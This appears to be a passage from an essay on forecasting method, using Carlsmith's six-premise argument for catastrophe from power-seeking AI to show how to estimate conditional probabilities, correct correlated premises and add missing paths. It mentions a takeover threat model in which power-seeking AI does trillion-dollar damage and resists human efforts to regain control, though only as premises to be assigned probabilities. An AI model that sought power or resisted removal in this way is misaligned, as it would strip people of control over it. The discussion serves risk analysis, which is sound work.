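A forecaster should first check that the gap between the direct estimate and the product is real. Carlsmith's estimate shifted so much with his mood that he would learn little from the difference between a direct estimate of 8% and a product of 5%. Katja Grace, an AI researcher, suggested that people can hold only part of the evidence in mind at once, and that different parts come to mind at different times. If so, several direct estimates made on different days would be a better guide than one.

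If a large gap remains, it is best to find the cause. If the direct estimate is 20% and the product is 5%, both can be right only if other paths lead to catastrophe in about 16% of the cases where some premise is false. A forecaster who can name paths that likely should estimate their probability separately and add it to the product. If she can think only of unlikely ones, she should look for a premise that deserves a higher probability, or doubt her direct estimate.

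She should change a premise's probability only for a reason that concerns that premise. For example, she might realize that she had estimated the chance of disempowerment while picturing AI systems too weak to cause a trillion dollars of damage. Raising all six probabilities a little until they multiply to 20% would remove the gap, but the product would then only repeat the direct estimate.

Sometimes the direct estimate should change instead. The forecaster may see from the chain that she overlooked one condition, that people have to fail to contain a misbehaving AI. Her 20% should then fall. Carlsmith had this benefit in mind when he warned that direct estimates can hide how many things a conclusion requires. If the direct estimate is below the product, as it was for the superforecaster who gave 12% directly and 16% by multiplying, adding paths will widen the gap.

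Averaging makes most sense when she can find nothing wrong with either number. She should first increase the product to account for alternative paths to the conclusion, because otherwise she is averaging an estimate of the conclusion's probability with a lower bound on it.

Averaging your estimate with other people's also requires judging how much to trust theirs. The writer with the eleven claims gave superforecasters 60% of the weight. Carlsmith moved his estimate only somewhat toward those of the superforecasters who reviewed his report, because their written arguments hadn't persuaded him and he had already accounted for the fact that many thoughtful people were less worried than he was. He also doubted how far their record on shorter-term questions applied to this one.

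The forecaster can publish the original direct estimate, the original product and the reason for any change. Readers can then tell whether she found a mistake in a premise or just preferred one of the numbers.

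## How can the probability of each premise be estimated better?

A forecaster who thinks a premise has the wrong probability needs a better way to estimate it than adjusting it until the product looks right. The errors that make a product too low have different causes, so they need different corrections. For example, listing alternative paths won't help someone who barely updates on the earlier premises. Researchers have tested some of the corrections, mostly with picture cards, colored balls and general-knowledge questions. Almost all of the corrections can also make an estimate too high.

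### When one fact lies behind every premise

A jar contains 100 jelly beans, all of one color, which is equally likely to be red, green or blue. The probability that all 100 are blue is 1/3. Each bean has a 1/3 chance of being blue, but multiplying 1/3 by itself 100 times gives about 2 × 10⁻⁴⁸, which is wrong because once you know the first bean's color, you know the color of the other 99. If each premise is that the next bean is blue, the first should get a probability of 1/3 and every later one 100%, given that the earlier beans were blue.

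Premises about the future are rarely so strongly correlated. Suppose instead that there are five premises and two equally likely kinds of world. In one kind, each premise has a 90% chance of being true, and in the other, each has a 20% chance. A forecaster who doesn't know which kind she lives in should give each premise, considered alone, a 55% chance. Multiplying the five probabilities gives about 5%.

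The true chance that all five hold is the average over the two kinds of world:

0.5 × 0.9⁵ + 0.5 × 0.2⁵ ≈ 30%

The table shows how a correct chain gets there.

| Premise | Chance of the 90% world, given the earlier premises | Conditional probability of this premise | Product so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 55% | 55% |
| 2 | 82% | 77% | 43% |
| 3 | 95% | 87% | 37% |
| 4 | 99% | 89% | 33% |
| 5 | 99.8% | 90% | 30% |

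After supposing that two premises are true, the forecaster should already be 95% sure that she lives in the 90% world. Her later estimates of almost 90% follow from that supposed evidence, though they might look overconfident.

The forecaster can also overestimate how much the premises have in common, which makes the product too high. If she gives each premise a 100% chance in one world and a 10% chance in the other, each still averages 55%, but the chance that all five are true rises to 50%.

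### Supposing is weaker than learning

In principle, supposing that a premise is true should change a forecast as much as learning that it is true. Zhao, Crupi and colleagues tested this in *Updating* (2012) with questions about Bill Clinton's results in 20 swing states in 1992. Some students watched the experimenter look up whether Clinton had won or lost one state, then estimated the chance of the same result in another. Other students only supposed the first result, and a third group estimated the second state with no information about the first.

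The average estimate was 64% after learning, 53% after supposing and 51% with no information, so supposing had hardly any effect. Forecasts made after supposing were about as accurate as answering 50% every time.

Each group had only 20 students, and the learners saw five real results during the session, which may have taught them something about the election as a whole. Two experiments with cards avoid that problem. Each card showed an animal and a color, and students estimated, for example, the chance that a card was green given that it showed a dog. Students who saw the dog were off by an average of 9 percentage points in one experiment and 13 in the other, while those who only supposed the card showed a dog were off by 16 and 21. But the answers of those who only supposed weren't lower on average, so supposing seems to make people less accurate without always making them too pessimistic.

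Aina, Amelio and Brütt (2024), in *Contingent Belief Updating*, ran a larger experiment with 450 people. A computer picked one of two bags containing known numbers of blue and orange balls, then drew a ball. People who saw its color and estimated which bag it came from were off by 7.2 points on average. People who had to suppose the color were off by about 11 and treated the ball as weaker evidence than it was. People were less accurate when they answered for both possible colors in advance. Aina and colleagues had asked 38 economists for predictions, and only one expected this result.

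The two-world example shows roughly how much this matters. Each true premise should multiply the odds of the 90% world by 4.5 (0.9 divided by 0.2). At the rates Aina and colleagues estimated, people would multiply them by about 3.1 after seeing such evidence and 2.6 after supposing it. A forecaster who used 2.6 for every premise would give all the premises together a 24% chance instead of 30%. If supposing moved her the same small share of the way as in the election experiment (2 points out of 13), she would get about 7%.

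I expect real chains to be more like the election experiment, because a forecaster has to work out for herself how much one event shows about another. The larger experiment is better evidence that the problem exists, but it may understate the problem's size.

*Limited belief propagation and contingent thinking* (Ellis and Spiegler, 2026) offers a theory of why this happens. It models people who can draw inferences from facts they know but draw fewer, or none, from facts they are only supposing. Such people treat related events as unrelated, even when they know how the events are connected.

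Their main example is an auction in which each of two bidders has a private clue about an object's value. If you win with a low bid, the other bidder probably had a discouraging clue. A bidder who overlooks this will overestimate the object's value, so poor conditioning can also make an estimate too high. Bidders do better in auctions where they can watch the price rise and see when others drop out. A forecaster can't observe the events of 2070 in advance, but she can revise her chain of estimates whenever a premise comes true, instead of relying on her earlier guess about what she would think.

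Ellis and Spiegler also show that being able to reason through more steps doesn't necessarily make someone's beliefs more accurate, so partly fixing a forecaster's reasoning can leave the forecaster worse off.

### How to ask for a conditional probability

These results suggest a procedure for each premise after the first:

1. Write down the probabilities of the earlier premises, and don't change them during the next steps.
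2. Describe how the earlier premises came true, without mentioning the next one.
3. Ask what those events show about your view of the world. Which of your beliefs turned out wrong, and who had expected this?
4. Estimate the probability that the next premise is true. On another day, estimate the probability that it is false.

Carlsmith's fifth premise is that AI systems will permanently disempower humanity. To estimate its probability, a forecaster first describes a world in which companies had strong reasons to build these systems, making them safe was much harder than making them attractive, and some of the systems sought power and did $1 trillion of damage. If she had expected testing to catch dangerous systems before anyone used them, she has to assume that it failed in this world. She can still think people will recover control, but she needs a reason that doesn't rely on the same testing.

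It makes sense to ask for the conditional probability directly, rather than ask for the probability that both events happen and divide it by the probability of the first. In an experiment with simple pictures, *On the provenance of judgments of conditional probability* found that direct answers were closer to the truth than calculated ones.

Asking what would happen if the earlier premise were false may also help. Some participants in Aina and colleagues' experiment answered for both a blue ball and an orange one. When the two colors were equally strong evidence, this fully offset the harm from supposing, but it did not when one color was stronger evidence. Premises are usually like the second case. If AI systems caused $1 trillion of damage, we would learn a lot about how hard they are to control, but we would learn little from another year without such damage.

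Nobody seems to have tested the whole procedure. Describing a future in detail is risky because people who imagine or explain a possibility become more confident that it is true, according to *Explanation, Imagination, and Confidence in Judgment* (1991), a review of experiments on this effect. This is why the forecaster fixes the earlier probabilities in the first step, before starting to write, and leaves out the next premise in the second.

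Even without a detailed story, conditional estimates can be much too high. In *Inflation of Conditional Predictions*, Koriat, Fiedler and Bjork (2006) asked 30 students what percentage of people would respond to one word with a particular second word. The students' average answer was 49.6%, but the true average was 9.4%. The researchers suggest that seeing the second word makes people notice whatever connects it to the first. Across their seven experiments, getting people to think about other possible responses did little to prevent the overestimates.

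The effect is probably smaller for premises, because a premise has only one alternative, its negation, while someone's first response could be any of hundreds of words. But a forecaster who reads "humanity loses control" right after "AI does $1 trillion of damage" may well notice how naturally the first leads to the second and forget how the first could happen without the second. If her two answers in the fourth step add up to more than 100%, at least one is too high.

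### Working through each world separately

Another way to improve the estimates is to name a possible shared cause, such as a sudden jump in AI abilities, and estimate the premises' probabilities separately with and without it. Suppose a forecaster accepts Carlsmith's first two premises and gives a sudden jump a 30% chance. The table shows invented probabilities for the next three premises, each conditional on the earlier ones.

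| Premise | Sudden jump (30%) | Gradual progress (70%) | Weighted average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alignment difficulty | 70% | 30% | 42% |
| High-impact failures | 90% | 50% | 62% |
| Disempowerment | 80% | 20% | 38% |
| Product of the three | 50% | 3% | 10% |

The figures in the last column are close to Carlsmith's 40%, 65% and 40%, and both sets multiply to about 10%. But the correct probability that all three premises are true is the weighted average of the two worlds' *products*, 0.3 × 50% + 0.7 × 3%, which is about 17%. If we keep his probabilities for the other three premises, the risk rises from about 5% to 8.5%.

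This shows that someone who had made the mistake could have written down almost the same numbers as Carlsmith. Carlsmith himself may not have made it, because his figures may already allow for a shared cause.

Experiments give some support for estimating this way. *Conditioned assessment of subjective probabilities* tested business students on 32 general-knowledge questions. For each question, the students gave probabilities conditional on a related event, and the researchers combined these mathematically. According to the paper, the combined answers were more accurate than direct ones, and more consistent when the students answered again. But each combined answer was an average over cases for a single question, so the experiments don't show that people can handle a chain of premises within each case.

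A forecaster who can't name the cause could estimate how strongly the premises are related. When Clemen, Fischer and Winkler (2000), in *Assessing dependence*, compared six ways of getting people to judge how closely variables are related, simply asking for a correlation was the most accurate. If two premises each have probability *p* and their correlation is *r*, then

P(second given first) = *p* + *r*(1 − *p*)

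With *p* at 55% and *r* at 0.5, this gives about 77%, the same as the second line of the two-world table. It is a quick way to check one step, but with three or more premises, the correlations between pairs no longer determine the probability that all are true.

### When a rival expected it

The third step of the procedure is to ask who had expected the earlier premises to come true, because forecasters often build chains of premises to answer someone who disagrees with them. If that person thought the early premises were likely and the forecaster didn't, each one that comes true is evidence for that person's view.

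For example, suppose you give each of five premises a 30% chance, your rival gives each 90%, and you think there is a 10% chance that your rival's view is right. Each true premise triples the odds in your rival's favor. By the time you reach the fifth premise, you should be 90% confident in the other view, and the chain looks like this:

36% × 45% × 60% × 75% × 84% ≈ 6%

Your own view alone would have given 0.24%, so nearly all of the 6% comes from the possibility that your rival is right.

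When you multiply the probabilities of an argument's premises, your result should be at least as high as a rival's result multiplied by the chance that the rival's figures are right. Thorstad's figures for Carlsmith's premises multiply to about 0.00002%, while Carlsmith's own multiply to about 5%. If Thorstad gave even a 1% chance that Carlsmith's figures are right, his total should be at least 0.05%, more than 2,000 times higher.

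If a rival's estimates have repeatedly proved better than yours, you have good reason to doubt your next one, even if you don't know why the rival was right. For example, a trader who has lost money betting against the market on three unrelated shares has good reason to hesitate before a fourth such bet.

A mathematical version of this argument comes from the theory of logical induction, which describes an ideal reasoner that assigns probabilities to mathematical statements before it can prove them. In this version, an efficient program writes an endless list of statements that are consistent with what the reasoner takes for granted. The reasoner estimates the probability of each statement, assuming all the earlier ones are true. As the list gets longer, its estimates approach 100% because it has in effect learned to trust the program. This happens even if the statements are unrelated and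 the reasoner would have doubted each one alone. But the theorem concerns the long run, so it doesn't determine how much trust a forecaster should have after four or five premises.

A forecaster can also update toward the wrong view. Many people who expect powerful AI soon also expect it to go well. Among Carlsmith's reviewers, the anonymous software engineer gave the timelines premise a 90% probability, while Kokotajlo, who was much more worried, gave it 77%. If the systems arrive by 2070, that slightly favors the engineer's view over Kokotajlo's, and the engineer gives high-impact failures only a 10% chance. A forecaster who took their arrival as evidence for the pessimists would make her later probabilities too high.

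### Checking numbers that seem too cautious

People give some premises 80% when they deserve 95%, because 95% sounds arrogant. In a related finding, Fox and Clemen (2005), in *Subjective probability assessment in decision analysis*, showed that people who divide probability among a list of possibilities tend to give each a nearly equal share. For a premise that is either true or false, an equal share is 50%.

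Someone estimating the probability of a premise can check her answer by dividing the possibilities differently and estimating again. If she chooses between "alignment is much harder" and "alignment is not much harder", she may drift toward 50% for the first. If "not much harder" is split into "somewhat harder" and "no harder", she may drift toward 33%. *Partition-edit-count* found that grouping the possibilities differently, or slightly changing the wording, also affected answers to questions about conditional probability. If her answer changes a lot, she probably doesn't have much evidence for it.

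Odds are useful for high probabilities because percentages make them look closer together than they are. A probability of 80% means odds of 4 to 1, 90% means 9 to 1, 95% means 19 to 1 and 99% means 99 to 1. When Greenblatt raised his estimate for strong incentives from 90% to 95%, he roughly doubled the odds, although the change would raise the product of the premises' probabilities by only about 6%. A forecaster can test an estimate of 80% by asking whether she would risk $19 to win $1 on the premise. If she would do so happily, the estimate is too low.

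She can also estimate the chance that the premise is false and explain where that estimate comes from. Carlsmith does this for several premises. His 20% chance that strong incentives will be absent comes mainly from the possibility that systems that plan and understand power will not be very useful for most tasks. He gives three reasons for his 35% chance that high-impact failures will not occur: people may respond well to early warnings, the systems may be too limited to do so much damage, and everyone involved will have strong incentives to avoid such a harmful mistake.

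Writing out these reasons lets readers check for double counting. Carlsmith had already used regulation and other incentives to be careful as a reason to doubt the third premise, since they make risky systems less attractive to deploy. If that premise is true, those incentives have at least partly failed, so they should count for less against the fourth. He may have allowed for this, since he says the earlier premises raise his estimate for the fourth "a lot", but a reader who wants to challenge his 65% can ask whether he did.

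A reference class, a set of similar past cases, can help too. For disempowerment, the right class would be disasters that had already done something like $1 trillion of damage. Carlsmith puts the cost of Chernobyl at about $770 billion and cites an estimate of $16 trillion for Covid-19 in the United States. He also notes that nuclear accidents led some countries to cut back on nuclear power. People recovered from these disasters, which is a reason for optimism. But a power-seeking AI, unlike radioactive contamination, would try to stop people from getting rid of it. The class is also too small and imperfect to determine whether 10% or 40% is right.

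Each of these checks can make an estimate too high. Someone who already wants to say 95% can choose a favorable reference class, such as profitable technologies that companies went on to build. Odds make a difference between probabilities clearer but add no evidence. People who feel certain are also often wrong. Koriat, Lichtenstein and Fischhoff (1980) cite experiments in which people were wrong about 20% of the time when they felt completely certain, even though they were willing to bet money on those answers.

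People also tend to be overconfident about hard questions and underconfident about easy ones. So the advice to be more confident fits a premise like "there will be strong incentives to build useful machines" better than one about whether humanity could regain control of them. A forecaster should raise a premise's probability because of something she knows about that premise, not because the argument has six premises.

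### Adding the missing paths

Better probabilities for the premises still leave out catastrophes that happen even though a premise is false. Carlsmith added "a percentage point or two" to cover all of these, and psychologists have found that people set such catch-all figures too low.

*Fault Trees* (Fischhoff, Slovic and Lichtenstein, 1978) studied how people judge diagrams of the causes that might keep a car from starting. People hardly noticed when a diagram omitted some causes, and they thought a cause was more important when the diagram split it into two branches. *Where Is the Fault in Fault-Trees* (1994) confirmed that when researchers remove branches, people don't transfer all of the missing probability to "all other" causes. An important reason is that unlisted causes don't easily come to mind.

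The forecaster should therefore name the missing paths without counting the same future twice. One way is to sort the paths by the first premise that turns out to be false in each. Carlsmith's examples of alternative paths fit this scheme well. The chances in the second column below follow from his original figures, while those in the fourth are invented.

| First false premise | Chance | A path that remains | Chance of catastrophe in that case | Added risk |
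|---|---|---|---|---|
| Timelines | 35% | Less capable systems seek power | 1% | 0.4 points |
| Incentives | 13% | Someone builds the systems out of curiosity | 4% | 0.5 points |
| Alignment difficulty | 31% | Someone deploys a plainly unsafe system | 5% | 1.6 points |
| Any of the last three | 16% | Almost none | 0% | 0 points |

These add about 2.4 points, raising the total from 5.1% to about 7.6%. The third line matters most. Someone who shared Soares's worry about reckless deployment might raise its 5% to 20%, which would make the total about 12%. The lines can't overlap, because only one premise can be the first to fail. The forecaster also needs to give only one number per line, however many stories she can think of.

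That last restriction is important because naming paths can easily make the total too high. *Disjunctive arguments can be a reverse multiple stage* warns about long lists of paths to the same outcome, and the car study suggests that splitting a path in two makes it seem more likely. Fault tree studies show that catch-all estimates tend to be too low, but not that a forecaster's list of missing paths will have the right total. Forecasters need to take the same care with conditional trees.

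### Changing the list

Writing an argument another way may reveal whether the wording or number of its premises is distorting the answer. Carlsmith tried this in the appendix to his report. Besides his three-premise version, he wrote two versions about things going well, one with three steps and one with six. Both start with a 35% chance that the systems won't be feasible and give about a 95% chance of avoiding this kind of catastrophe.

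However, each number in the positive versions is 100% minus the matching number in the negative one. The total had to come out the same, so we can't learn from it how Carlsmith would have answered if he had seen only the positive wording. To find out, someone would have to randomly assign people to different versions.

His three-premise version reveals a small inconsistency. It leaves out the requirement for strong incentives, so it should be at least as likely as the six-premise version. But its figures of 65%, 35% and 20% multiply to 4.6%, compared with 5.1% for the longer version. To be consistent, he would have to raise the last figure to at least 23%. The difference is tiny, and he warns that small differences are not meaningful, but he could find a larger mistake by comparing the two versions in the same way.

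The range Carlsmith got matters more. It runs from about 1% with low estimates to about 40% with high ones. If all six premises had the same probability, that probability would be 46% in the low case and 86% in the high case. He also drew the probabilities at random from distributions, which gave a somewhat narrower range, but he noted that this misses some correlations. If one underlying belief affects every premise, the probabilities will all be high or all be low more often than with independent draws, where this is rare.

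A forecaster can ask how much she trusts the high estimates and the low estimates, each as a whole set, instead of choosing a middle value for every premise and multiplying those. If she gives the high set a 10% chance of being right and the low set a 90% chance, she should put the risk at 4.9%, almost exactly Carlsmith's original figure. If she thinks the two sets are equally likely to be right, she should put it at about 20%.

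She could also list separately what catastrophe requires and what survival requires, as Soares suggested. *A model based approach to AI existential risk* describes a discussion of a model based on Carlsmith's premises. The participants thought his framing was biased toward optimism, but that replacing it with one in which survival needs many things to go right would create a bias toward pessimism. They wanted to balance the two framings, and to give evidence from outside the model as much weight as the model itself.

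Hickman's two estimates show how much the choice of premises can matter. With Carlsmith's premises, she gave 80% for timelines, 95% for incentives, 80% for alignment difficulty, 60% for high-impact failures, 55% for disempowerment and 80% for catastrophe, which multiply to 16.1%. She then used premises from another forecaster, Jonathan Mann. She gave AI a 30.4% chance of having the motive to cause doom, 10% for the means, 60% for the opportunity and 95% for all three coming together in the same place, which multiply to 1.7%.

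Mann's list is shorter but gave the lower answer, so the number of premises can't explain the difference. Hickman recommends trying several models, averaging their results with more weight on the models that make the most sense, and then relying on intuition. A simple average of her two results is 8.9%, and an average on a logarithmic scale is 5.2%.

But her figures also seem to contradict each other, and averaging would hide this. An AI that causes an existential catastrophe must have had the means to cause one. If the chance of catastrophe is 16.1%, the chance that AI will have the means can't be only 10%, unless the two models cover different periods or different kinds of catastrophe. Before averaging, she should decide whether the 10% is too low or whether she was too pessimistic about Carlsmith's premises.
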